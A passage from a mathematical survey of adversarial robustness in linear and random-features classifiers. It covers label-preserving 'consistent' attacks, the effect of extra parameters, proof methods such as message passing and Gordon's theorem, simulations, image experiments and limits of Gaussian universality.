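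The attack term is small because the attack shifts all margins by the same amount, which hardly helps a classifier fit random labels. The exact equations instead describe the trained student's alignment and attack ratio, so they can show how much alignment the ℓ1 penalty loses, over what range of budgets its lower boundary error makes up for that loss, and which intermediate exponents do better than both standard penalties.

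## Attacks that leave the true label unchanged, and the effect of extra parameters

Robust error compares the student's prediction on an attacked input with the label of the original input, even if the attack has moved the input across the teacher's decision boundary. In the noiseless Euclidean example with a budget of 0.5, the teacher has a robust error of 38.3 per cent, although its own predictions define the labels, because the attack moves that share of inputs into the other class.

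### When an attack changes the class

Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, object to counting a changed prediction as an error when the perturbation also changes the true label. If a small perturbation turns a picture of a dog into one that people also see as a cat, a classifier that answers "cat" is correct. They propose limiting movement along the signal direction separately from the total size of the perturbation.

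Their example uses images of 19 × 19 pixels with noise of variance 1, in which only the central pixel depends on the class, with a mean of +4 in one class and −4 in the other. The attacker can change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 5.7, which is 30 per cent of the noise's typical length. The best classifier uses only the central pixel and misclassifies 0.003 per cent of unperturbed images. According to their formulas, its error rises to 96 per cent if the attacker can change that pixel by the full 5.7, but only to 0.3 per cent if the attacker can change it by at most 1.2.

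*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) applies the same objection to the tradeoff between clean and robust error, calling the tradeoff an illusion that arises when a perturbation changes the true label. Under a definition of robust risk that excludes such perturbations, the classifiers that minimise clean risk and those that minimise robust risk are both Bayes-optimal, so the two goals do not conflict.

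### Perturbations orthogonal to the teacher

Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) call an attack consistent if it changes the student's prediction but leaves the teacher's score exactly as it was. For a linear teacher, this means w⋆·δ = 0. They define two error rates:

- The consistent robust error is the share of fresh inputs that the student gets wrong after the worst perturbation with w⋆·δ = 0.
- The consistent boundary error is the share that the student classifies correctly but that such a perturbation can flip.

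As with ordinary attacks, the robust error is the clean error plus the boundary error.

The existence of a consistent attack depends on how far the attacker can now shift the student's score. For any number k, the constraint gives w·δ = (w − kw⋆)·δ, which is at most ε·D(w − kw⋆). By convex duality, the attacker can reach the smallest of these upper bounds, so the largest shift is ε·D_c(w), where

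D_c(w) = min over k of D(w − kw⋆).

A consistent attack on the input x therefore exists exactly when ε·D_c(w) ≥ |w·x|. This is the condition for ordinary attacks with D_c in place of D.

Under a Euclidean attack, the best k removes the student's whole component along the teacher, so D_c(w) is the length of the component orthogonal to the teacher. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, √(q − m²/ρ) replaces √q. The attack ratio falls from 1 to √(1 − ϑ²).

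For example, take the student (3, 4) from the first section and the teacher (1, 2). With a budget of 1, a consistent attack can shift the student's score by at most 0.89 in the Euclidean case and 1 in the ℓ∞ case, compared with 5 and 7 for ordinary attacks. The best consistent ℓ∞ attack is (−1, 0.5), which leaves the teacher's score x₁ + 2x₂ unchanged.

The consistent and ordinary robust errors differ only in the shift, so the consistent robust error at budget ε equals the ordinary robust error at the smaller budget ε·D_c(w)/D(w). For Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, Vilucchio and colleagues also prove that the consistent robust error at budget ε is at least D_c(w)/D(w) times the ordinary robust error at the same budget.

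The table gives the errors for independent coordinates of variance 1, noiseless labels and a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The fifth column gives the error when the attacker may change the teacher's score but not its sign.

| Alignment ϑ | Clean | Consistent boundary | Consistent robust | Robust, label kept | Ordinary robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.191 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| 0.707 | 0.250 | 0.157 | 0.407 | 0.471 | 0.478 |
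| 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.101 | 0.245 | 0.377 | 0.406 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.079 | 0.290 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.383 |

At ϑ = 0.707, the attacker's shift is 0.5 × 0.707 = 0.354 in units of the score's standard deviation, so the consistent boundary error is Φ(0.354)² − 0.25 = 0.157. The slab of vulnerable inputs narrows as the student's direction approaches the teacher's and vanishes when the two coincide, which does not happen under an ordinary attack.

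For nearly aligned students, the consistent robust error is about 1.75 times the clean error at this budget. Both go to zero as the amount of data grows, while the ordinary robust error levels off at 0.383. When the teacher's weights are continuous, a student trained on finite data is never perfectly aligned with the teacher, so some consistent attacks always exist.

### Keeping the score and keeping the label

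Requiring w⋆·δ = 0 is stricter than requiring the label to stay the same. An attack that lowers an input's teacher score from 2 to 1.9 leaves the label unchanged but is not consistent. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat the consistent robust error as a lower bound on the error that label-preserving attacks can cause, and the ordinary robust error as an upper bound.

The fifth column of the table shows how much these bounds can differ. At ϑ = 0.707, forbidding the attack from changing the label lowers the robust error only from 0.478 to 0.471, whereas forbidding it from changing the score lowers the error to 0.407. As ϑ approaches 1, the label-preserving error approaches 0.25, and it drops to zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. This is because the attacker can push an input up to the teacher's boundary without crossing it, and there even the slightest misalignment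 can produce a mistake.

Whether more data can remove the vulnerability thus depends on how we treat these borderline inputs. If making a clear example ambiguous counts as a genuine change to the input, the consistent error is the better measure. If only a change of the true class counts, a quarter of inputs remain vulnerable however much data the student is trained on.

### What happens to the tradeoff

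Consistent attacks cannot change the teacher's score, so the teacher's consistent robust error equals its clean error. Since no linear classifier has a lower clean error, the teacher's direction minimises both errors, whatever the attack's norm and the covariance of the inputs.

This removes the conflict in the earlier two-block example, where c is the factor by which a student shrinks the teacher's weights on the fragile, low-variance block.

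| Factor c | Clean error | Ordinary robust error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the teacher) | 0 | 75.9% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 59.8% | 20.8% |
| 0.1 | 21.8% | 46.5% | 41.7% |
| 0 | 25.0% | 47.8% | 46.7% |

The two robust errors rank the students in nearly opposite orders. With unlimited data, robust training reduces c, which lowers the ordinary robust error but makes the student vulnerable to attacks that don't change the teacher's label.

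Vilucchio and colleagues suggest penalising the dual norm D(w) as a defence, because D_c(w) never exceeds it. This can help when the student's orthogonal component is mostly estimation noise. But a penalty that turns the student away from the teacher, as a uniform Euclidean penalty does in the two-block example, enlarges the orthogonal component relative to the scores.

With scarce data, a tradeoff can reappear even under consistent attacks, as it did in the noiseless regression example of Donhauser and colleagues.

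Consistent attacks are suitable for measuring robustness but not for training. Donhauser and colleagues note that training against perturbations orthogonal to the teacher requires knowing the teacher's direction, and would reveal it to the student. With noiseless regression data, the teacher has zero loss even under such an attack, while any other vector that fits the training data has a component orthogonal to the teacher, which raises its loss under the attack.

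### The latent variable model

In the models so far, the student has one weight for every coordinate of the teacher's input, so adding parameters also makes the teacher more complex. Vilucchio and colleagues separate the two with a latent variable model. A hidden Gaussian input z with d coordinates determines the label, but the student sees p features,

x = Fz + u,

where F is a fixed matrix and u is fresh noise. The student has p weights, and ψ = p/n is the ratio of parameters to samples.

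If p is at least d and the features are scaled so that the noise has variance 1, the first d features are √(p/d)·zⱼ + uⱼ and the others are pure noise. Increasing p therefore strengthens the signal in the first d features relative to the noise, but also adds more pure-noise features. The model imitates a two-layer neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights, with p as the width of that layer.

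The attacker perturbs z instead of x. A student with weights θ applies effective weights Fᵀθ to z, and the attacker can exploit only these effective weights. Let q_z be the part of the score's variance that comes from z, and let q be the total variance, including the noise. For a teacher of squared length d, the Euclidean attack ratio is √(q_z/q) for ordinary attacks and √((q_z − m²)/q) for consistent ones. Weight on the noise features increases the scores without helping the attacker, but it also lowers the alignment.

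Vilucchio and colleagues use Gordon's theorem to derive the self-consistent equations for this model, and they choose the best ridge penalty and training budget for each ψ. Over the range they plot, the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error stay almost level or rise slightly as ψ grows. The consistent robust error falls, and it falls faster with more examples per latent coordinate.

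A student without any tuning shows how the two consistent errors can move in opposite directions. Under ordinary training with a very strong ridge penalty, the weights are proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. For noiseless labels and p ≥ d, a common rescaling gives

- m = √(2/π),
- q_z = 2/π + (1 + d/p)/α,
- q = q_z + (d/p)(2/π + 2/α).

With α = n/d = 2 and a Euclidean test budget of 0.5, the errors are:

| Parameters per sample ψ | Clean | Consistent boundary | Consistent robust | Ordinary robust |
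|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 11.5% | 46.9% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 13.1% | 42.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 | 25.9% | 14.0% | 39.9% | 47.0% |
| unlimited | 23.1% | 14.9% | 38.0% | 46.3% |

Extra features improve the alignment, which lowers the clean error. They also reduce the noise in the score, so the same attack is larger relative to a typical score, and the consistent attack ratio rises from 0.55 to 0.66. The attack can now flip more inputs that the student classifies correctly, so the consistent boundary error rises, but by less than the clean error falls. The ordinary robust error falls slightly for this student, unlike in the tuned examples.

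### The predicted reversal at extreme sizes

For the logistic loss, noiseless labels and Euclidean attacks, Proposition 4.11 of Vilucchio and colleagues predicts that both consistent errors eventually reverse direction as ψ goes to infinity at a fixed α. The consistent robust error rises towards Φ(ε_g), and the consistent boundary error falls towards Φ(ε_g) − 0.5. At ε_g = 0.5, these limits are 69.1 and 19.1 per cent, the values for a student that has learned nothing about the teacher. The simulations show only the trends before the predicted reversal.

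The prediction is doubtful because it relies on an equation for m that is inconsistent with the accompanying equations for the student's size, which imply that m should be larger by a factor of √(p/d). When this factor is included, the alignment stays positive as features are added instead of vanishing, and the reversal no longer follows.

A direct argument supports the corrected version. When features vastly outnumber examples, the training examples' noise vectors are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so they act like an additional ridge penalty on a student trained directly on z. Such a student still learns about the teacher, as the last row of the table illustrates.

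Vilucchio and colleagues state in the abstract listed by the conference that vulnerability to label-preserving attacks grows with overparameterisation. In the full paper's abstract, they instead say that the effect depends on the error measure and the regime.

### Random-features regression

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, find more harm from extra parameters. Their teacher is linear with Gaussian label noise, and the student predicts

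Σ θ_ℓ (max(v_ℓ·x, 0) − 1/√(2π)),

a weighted sum of N nonlinear features. The vectors v_ℓ are random with length 1, and training changes only the weights θ_ℓ. They use the squared loss and Euclidean attacks with the same budget in training and testing, and they let N, n and d grow in proportion.

Their proof reduces this nonlinear model to a linear one. Each feature behaves like half of v_ℓ·x plus independent noise of variance 0.09, much like a feature in the latent variable model. The attack also simplifies, because a perturbation of fixed size switches very few features on or off. For nearly every input, the attacker can therefore shift the prediction by about the same amount, ε times the square root of

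¼‖Σ θ_ℓ v_ℓ‖² + ¼ Σ θ_ℓ².

The first term comes from the part of the prediction that is linear in x. The second term arises because different inputs activate different features, and it grows with every weight, including weights that only fit noise. In the latent variable model, by contrast, the attacker cannot exploit weights on pure-noise features.

With almost no attack, the risk shows double descent and is lowest as N/n goes to infinity. With three examples per input dimension, noiseless labels and budgets up to 0.5, the robust risk is lowest at a finite N/n above 1, and adding features beyond that point raises it. In one example with a budget of 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, the robust risk rises with N/n over the whole plotted range. With that much data, even a model with N/n = 0.1 has at least ten features per input dimension, which is more than enough to represent a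 linear teacher.

For budgets of 1 or more, Hassani and Javanmard find that robust training does worse than predicting zero at every N/n they plot. When labels are noisy, this is largely because the attack is so strong. For a teacher of length 1, noise variance 0.5 and a budget of 1, the best shrunken copy of the teacher has a robust risk of 1.499, compared with 1.5 for predicting zero, so even knowing the teacher's direction exactly would barely help.

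They also discuss an apparently opposite result, that a model needs many parameters to fit its training data exactly and still vary smoothly. The two results are compatible because a robust model need not fit the data exactly. A smaller model can have larger training errors but an output that changes less when an attacker moves the input.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports a more favourable effect of extra parameters in classifiers. With Gaussian random features, robustness was low with few features and increased steadily as more were added, under both the squared and the cross-entropy loss. With Laplacian features and the squared loss, robust accuracy varied erratically.

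### Many coordinates, few underlying variables

*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) shows that extra coordinates can remove the tradeoff between clean and ordinary robust error. The label depends on k latent variables z, and the classifier's input is x = φ(Wz), where W is a d × k matrix with d > k and φ is an increasing function applied to each coordinate. The attacker perturbs x.

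The reason is easiest to see when φ(t) = t and the attack is Euclidean. The score w·x equals (Wᵀw)·z, so its standard deviation within a class is ‖Wᵀw‖ and the attack ratio is ‖w‖/‖Wᵀw‖. For weights in the k-dimensional subspace that contains the data, this ratio is at most 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of W. If the rows of W have length 1 and all its singular values are equal, this bound is √(k/d), so the attack becomes weaker relative to the signal as more coordinates carry information about the same latent variables.

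In one example, two classes are centred at μ and −μ in the latent space, μ has length 1, and the attack has size 1. The lowest clean error is 15.9 per cent for every d/k. The classifier that achieves it has a robust error of 50 per cent at d/k = 1, 18.4 per cent at d/k = 100 and 16.1 per cent at d/k = 10,000.

Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the boundary error of this classifier goes to zero whenever ε/σ does, both for Gaussian mixtures and for labels from a noisy teacher. For ℓp attacks with p ≥ 2, the condition is that εd^(1/2 − 1/p)/σ goes to zero.

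A poor classifier can fail to gain this protection. For example, a classifier that uses only the first observed coordinate has a boundary error of about 34 per cent at ε = 1 when k is large, no matter how many other coordinates are available.

Robust training finds protected weights without using W. A component of w outside the data's subspace doesn't change any training score, but it makes w longer, which increases the attacked loss, so training removes it. For φ(t) = t, Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the boundary error of the robustly trained classifier vanishes under the same condition on ε/σ. In simulations with 100 coordinates and 300 examples, the boundary error also fell as d/k grew for three nonlinear choices of φ.

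### Why the answers differ

An added parameter has a different role in each model:

| Model | Attacker changes | Error measured | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variable classifier | the hidden input | consistent robust error | falls over the plotted range |
| Latent variable classifier | the hidden input | ordinary robust error | level or slightly higher |
| Random-features regression | the input to the features | ordinary robust risk | often rises, depending on budget and data |
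| Few latent variables, many coordinates | the observed coordinates | boundary error of suitable classifiers | falls to zero if the signal grows fast enough |

In the last model, the attacker must spread a fixed budget over a growing number of informative coordinates. In the latent variable model, the attack acts before the features are formed, so adding features does not weaken it.

The effect of extra features also depends on the loss. Under a strong attack, a regression student does best by predicting values close to zero, so extra features can help it only a little. A classifier benefits from them whenever the improvement in alignment outweighs any increase in the attack ratio.

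The amount of data determines how much the student's alignment with the teacher can still improve. If the student already has enough features to represent the teacher and enough examples to learn it, extra features mainly add noise for it to fit. But if the existing features are too noisy to reveal the teacher's direction, extra features can lower the clean error by more than they raise the boundary error.

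## How far the predictions hold: proofs, simulations, real data and networks

The replica calculation assumes without proof that the number of copies can be taken from whole numbers to zero and that the limits can be exchanged. Two other methods give proofs of equations of the same kind when the inputs are Gaussian, the teacher is linear and the loss is convex. The evidence that the predictions hold outside these assumptions is much weaker.

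### Message passing and state evolution

Tanner and colleagues prove their equations by studying a version of generalised approximate message passing that trains the robust student. In each round, the algorithm calculates every example's score from the current weights and applies the proximal operator of the loss to it. It then uses the resulting changes in the scores to update the weights, and shrinks them according to the penalty. For robust training, the algorithm also calculates two numbers in each round, P from the weights and P̂ from the pulls of the examples.

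Each round also subtracts a correction, the Onsager term, because weights that have already adapted to an example give it a misleading score. For example, suppose that the labels are coin flips and that the first round sets w = Σ yᵢxᵢ/√d. The score of example i is then

yᵢ‖xᵢ‖²/d + Σ over j ≠ i of yⱼ xⱼ·xᵢ/d.

The first term is close to yᵢ and comes from the example itself. The second is noise with variance α. At α = 2, the scores have the correct sign for 76 per cent of the training examples, although the labels are coin flips, which no classifier can predict on fresh inputs. The correction removes the first term, leaving the score the example would have had if it had been left out of training.

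After this correction, the scores behave like Gaussian variables in every round, and a few numbers describe their distribution. These numbers follow a recursion called state evolution. Javanmard and Montanari proved in 2013 that state evolution becomes exact for a broad class of such algorithms as d grows. One round of state evolution is the same calculation as one iteration of the self-consistent equations, so iterating the equations also tracks the algorithm round by round.

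The gradient of the training loss is zero at any point where the algorithm stops changing. If the loss is convex, any such point is a global minimum, so the algorithm has found the trained student. If the loss is not convex, the point could be a poor local minimum.

The 2013 theorem covers a fixed number of rounds, and Tanner and colleagues show that the algorithm returns the trained student if it converges. They also give a second argument that does not use the algorithm. With P and P̂ held fixed, robust training becomes ordinary training with a shifted loss and an extra ridge penalty, and Loureiro and colleagues had already proved the formulas for that problem. Two further conditions then determine P and P̂.

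The theorem requires attack and defence matrices with bounded singular values, chosen independently of the teacher. As printed, its equations also require the attack's axes to coincide with the data's principal directions, because they use only the diagonal entries of the attack matrix in those directions. Suppose that the data have equal variances, that λ + V̂ = P̂ = 1, and that half of the defence matrix's eigenvalues are 0.5 and half are 1.5. The correct value of V is the average of 1/1.5 and 1/2.5, or 0.533. Rotating the axes by 45° in pairs makes every diagonal entry 1, and the printed equation then gives 0.5. The Block Feature Model avoids this problem because all its matrices are diagonal.

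### Gordon's comparison theorem

Gordon's theorem replaces the random data matrix with two random vectors. To apply it, one treats the training scores z = Xw/√d as separate variables, where the rows of X are the training inputs, and enforces this relation with a vector of multipliers u. Training becomes a minimisation over w and z and a maximisation over u, in which X appears only in the product uᵀXw. The theorem compares this problem with a simpler one, in which

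‖w‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·w

takes the place of uᵀXw. Here g has n independent standard Gaussian entries and h has d. With 2,000 examples and 1,000 weights, 3,000 random numbers replace two million.

The smallest length of Xw over all w of length 1 gives a small example of the comparison. It measures how strongly the data constrain w in the direction they constrain least, and it equals the minimum over w of the maximum of uᵀXw over all u of length 1. In the simpler problem, the best u points along g and the best w points against h, so the answer is ‖g‖ − ‖h‖, or about √n − √d. With n = 2,000 and d = 1,000 this is 13.1, which is also the large-matrix value for the original problem.

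In general, Gordon's inequality shows only that the original minimum is unlikely to be much lower than the minimum of the simpler problem. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi added the reverse inequality for problems that are convex in the minimisation variables and concave in the maximisation variables. The two minima then converge to the same value. Robust training of a linear model with a convex, decreasing loss meets these conditions because the training loss stays convex under attack.

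The same comparison also gives the order parameters. The proof restricts the simpler problem to students whose alignment differs from the predicted value. If this raises the minimum by a fixed margin, the trained student almost certainly has the predicted alignment. The labels depend on X through the teacher's scores, so the proof treats the teacher's direction separately and applies the theorem to the remaining directions.

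Vilucchio and colleagues (2024, 2026) take this route in their proofs, which cover general ℓp attacks but require equal variances. The message-passing proof allows unequal variances but covers only ellipsoidal attacks.

Vilucchio, Dandi, Gerbelot and Krzakala proved replica-symmetric formulas for non-convex linear models in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025). They used Gordon's inequality to bound the minimum loss from below and message passing to reach that bound. The proof holds under a stability condition that physicists had already conjectured. Robust training with the hinge or logistic loss doesn't need this extension, but it matters for non-convex losses that level off for badly misclassified examples.

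### What happens during training

Both proofs describe the student that minimises the training loss, whatever algorithm finds it, so they do not show how the learning rate or stopping time affects the result. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses these effects for stochastic gradient descent under Euclidean attacks. Each step draws a fresh example, finds its worst perturbation and moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussian classes, whose covariance matrices may differ but must have the same principal directions.

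The natural unit of time is d steps, so after time t the algorithm has seen td examples, or t per weight. Sabelli derives differential equations for the student's components along the principal directions of the data. Their solution gives the student's clean risk, robust risk, length and distance from the most robust student at every time. With high probability, the actual values differ from the solution by at most a constant times d^(−c), for any c below ½. The proof does not require a small learning rate.

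In linear regression, the average movement of the weights at each moment is that of ridge regression, with a changing learning rate and a changing penalty. Let γ be the chosen learning rate, ε the budget and s the student's length divided by its typical residual. The effective values are

- learning rate: γ(1 + √(2/π) ε s),
- ridge penalty: (ε² + √(2/π) ε/s)/(1 + √(2/π) ε s).

At ε = 0.5, a student with s = 0.1 has an effective penalty of 4.1, and one with s = 10 has a penalty of 0.06. The penalty therefore pulls a student with large residuals strongly towards zero. As the student's predictions improve, the penalty weakens and the effective learning rate rises. The same penalty formula determined how far to shrink the teacher in the regression results of Javanmard and colleagues, but here it applies throughout training.

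If s settles to a limit, each component of the student along a principal direction converges to its ridge regression value for the limiting penalty. In simulations s appears to settle, but the theorem assumes that it does. A constant learning rate also leaves a small amount of random noise in each direction. The next table gives solutions of the limiting equations for noiseless labels, independent coordinates of variance 1, a teacher of length 1 and a budget of 0.5. The risks are average squared errors, and each step multiplies the gradient of half the squared error by γ/d.

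| Learning rate γ | Final ridge penalty | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.047 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.28 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

All four rows have the same minimiser, the teacher, but at γ = 1 the robust risk is almost three times its minimum. Ordinary training on these data would reach zero risk at any learning rate below 2, because the residuals, and therefore the steps, vanish as the student approaches the teacher. Under attack, even the teacher has an error on every example, so the steps do not shrink to zero.

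For the same reason, Sabelli finds that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the most robust student. As the learning rate goes to zero, the limits agree with the known minimisers, including on the budgets at which noiseless isotropic regression starts to shrink the teacher (0.80) and removes it altogether (1.25).

Sabelli also compares two idealised schedules. Exact line search takes the step that lowers the robust risk most, and the Polyak step size brings the student as close as possible to the most robust student. They perform similarly when the variances are nearly equal. With very unequal variances and a small budget, line search can take much smaller steps, because the remaining error is in low-variance directions. A larger budget reduces the difference by raising the effective penalty. Neither schedule can be used directly in practice, since both require knowing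 the data distribution and the teacher.

These results concern a single pass through a stream of data, whereas the replica predictions concern repeated training on a fixed set until the loss reaches its minimum. A student trained to the minimum can fit the noise in individual examples, so its errors can differ from those of a one-pass student, even if both use the same number of examples.

### Simulations of the same model

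Tanner and colleagues trained students in 1,000 dimensions for single-block models and the two-block defences, with 20 runs per point. The average errors lie close to the theoretical curves across the plotted sample ratios.

The simulations of Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) used 500 dimensions and 10 runs, and varied the attack budget, the sample ratio and, in the latent variable model, the number of features. The ordinary and consistent errors again agreed with the theory. Sabelli's runs of stochastic gradient descent approach the predicted path as the dimension grows, for regression and for logistic regression on a mixture. Runs with the two idealised step sizes also follow the predicted paths, although the theorem does not formally cover learning rates calculated from the student's current state.

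This agreement is numerical and involves no parameters fitted to the simulated errors. It shows that the limiting formulas are usable at a few hundred dimensions. Averaging 20 runs reduces random fluctuations by a factor of about 4.5 but does not reduce any systematic error due to finite size, so close agreement suggests that this error is also small. The simulated data satisfy every assumption of the theorems, so these runs test the formulas and their accuracy at finite size but provide no evidence about other data.

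### Tests on images and with a trained network

Tanner and colleagues tested their account of robust and fragile features on two image datasets. They used two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and for Fashion-MNIST they separated odd from even class numbers. They replaced the pixels with principal components, keeping 2,500 for CIFAR-10 and 500 for Fashion-MNIST. These components are uncorrelated and ordered by variance, much like the features in the power-law version of the Block Feature Model.

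They first trained a linear classifier without an attack and scored each component by its contribution to the margin under attack. Components above a cutoff counted as robust. They then attacked all components, only the robust ones, or only the others. The clean errors were 22.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, and the attacks added these boundary errors:

| Components attacked | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
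|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Robust | 0.05 points | 0.3 points |
| Non-robust | 4.2 points | 2.0 points |

Nearly all of the vulnerability comes from the non-robust components. But Tanner and colleagues chose the cutoff by hand so that these components would account for most of the boundary error, which makes the result weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment shows that such a division exists in real images, but not that the theory could have predicted where it lies.

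In the second experiment, Tanner and colleagues trained robustly with three defence matrices: uniform, proportional to each component's variance, and inversely proportional to it. They report that the uniform and inverse defences worked better than the proportional one, which agrees with the recommendation derived from the model to protect low-variance features.

The clean errors differ from the model's curves for plentiful data, in which protecting fragile features lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the clean error was 19.5 per cent with the uniform defence, 19.7 per cent with the inverse one and 22.1 per cent with the proportional one. Protecting the low-variance components improved accuracy by almost 3 points over ordinary training. Scarce data could explain this. Two CIFAR-10 classes contain 10,000 training images, at most four per component, and with so few examples, shrinking noisy weights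 can reduce both clean and robust error. Fashion-MNIST has up to 120 examples per component, and its three clean errors were between 3.91 and 3.95 per cent, practically the same as without a defence.

For the latent variable model, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) replaced the linear student with a trained two-layer network of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The network reproduced the qualitative trends on data from the same Gaussian model. With more parameters, the consistent robust error fell while the consistent boundary error rose slightly. They also ran experiments on other latent variable models, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

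The image and network tests support the direction of some effects but not their size. Testing the predicted error rates on images would require estimating the covariance and an effective teacher from the data, solving the equations and comparing the result with the measured errors. The earlier network experiments by Tsipras and colleagues and by Clarysse and colleagues also support only the predicted pattern of gains and losses.

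### Gaussian universality

A linear classifier depends on its inputs only through weighted sums of many coordinates. By the central limit theorem, these sums can be nearly Gaussian even when the inputs are not, as with real data. Gaussian universality is the stronger claim that, in the high-dimensional limit, training on non-Gaussian features gives the same errors as training on Gaussian features with the same means and covariances. Researchers have proved it for several kinds of features and losses. Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) rely on such results, including those of Hu and Lu, to treat the latent variable model as equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights.

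Worst-case perturbations can weaken universality in two ways. The first arises when the student has few nonzero weights. If the attacker perturbs the input coordinates of a linear model directly, the attack term in the training loss depends only on the weights, so it is the same for Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs. But universality also depends on the score being nearly Gaussian close to the decision boundary, where the attack takes effect, and this requires the student to use many coordinates.

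Suppose that 10,000 coordinates each equal +1 or −1 at random, and that an ℓ∞ attacker can change each by up to 0.005. If a student has weight 1 on 9,999 coordinates and 0 on the other, its score has standard deviation 100, and the attacker can shift it by 50. The Gaussian formula correctly gives 38.3 per cent as the share of predictions the attacker can flip. If the student has weight 1 on only 99 coordinates and 0 on the rest, its score is always an odd whole number. The attacker can shift that score by at most 0.495, which is too little to flip any prediction, but the Gaussian formula gives 4 per cent. Since ℓ∞ robust training and ℓ1 penalties both tend to produce few nonzero weights, they can make the Gaussian approximation less accurate.

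The second problem arises when the attacker perturbs an input before a network turns it into features. Two sets of features can have the same means and covariances but respond differently to a change in the input. In the random-features model of Hassani and Javanmard, the Gaussian substitute treats part of each feature as independent noise, which an attacker could not influence. In the actual network this part depends on the input, so their formula for the attacker's shift contains the extra term ¼Σθ_ℓ². If the weights θ_ℓ have random signs, this term is about as large as the formula's other term, and the Gaussian substitute underestimates the shift by a factor of √2. For example, when the substitute puts 38 per cent of predictions within the attacker's reach, the true figure is 52 per cent.

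An equivalence proved for clean training may not hold for robust error. Hassani and Javanmard obtained the correct formula by deriving the attack term from the network before reducing the problem to a Gaussian one. In the latent variable model, the attacker changes the hidden variables but not the noise, and the model's robust errors may differ from those of the corresponding network under attacks on its inputs.

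### Assumptions that universality does not relax

Universality replaces the distribution of the features but keeps the rule that generates the labels. If the coordinates are independent Gaussians and the label is the sign of x₁x₂, reversing the sign of every coordinate leaves the label unchanged but flips every linear prediction, so any linear student has a clean error of 50 per cent, however much data it is trained on. The theory can describe such a task only if fixed nonlinear features make it close to linear.

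The attack matrices must be independent of the teacher, but this restricts only the shape of the set of allowed perturbations. The attacker still chooses the worst perturbation in that set for the particular student and input. The requirement excludes the attack exactly along the teacher and any defence built from an estimate of the teacher made with the same training data.

The lack of feature learning, which Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) list among the limits of their model, is a larger restriction. With fixed features, robust training can only change each feature's weight. A deep network can also replace a fragile feature with a more stable one that carries the same information, which could lower the robust error without the loss of accuracy that the linear model predicts. But it can also learn features that exploit noise in a small training set. The linear equations cannot predict which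 effect is larger.
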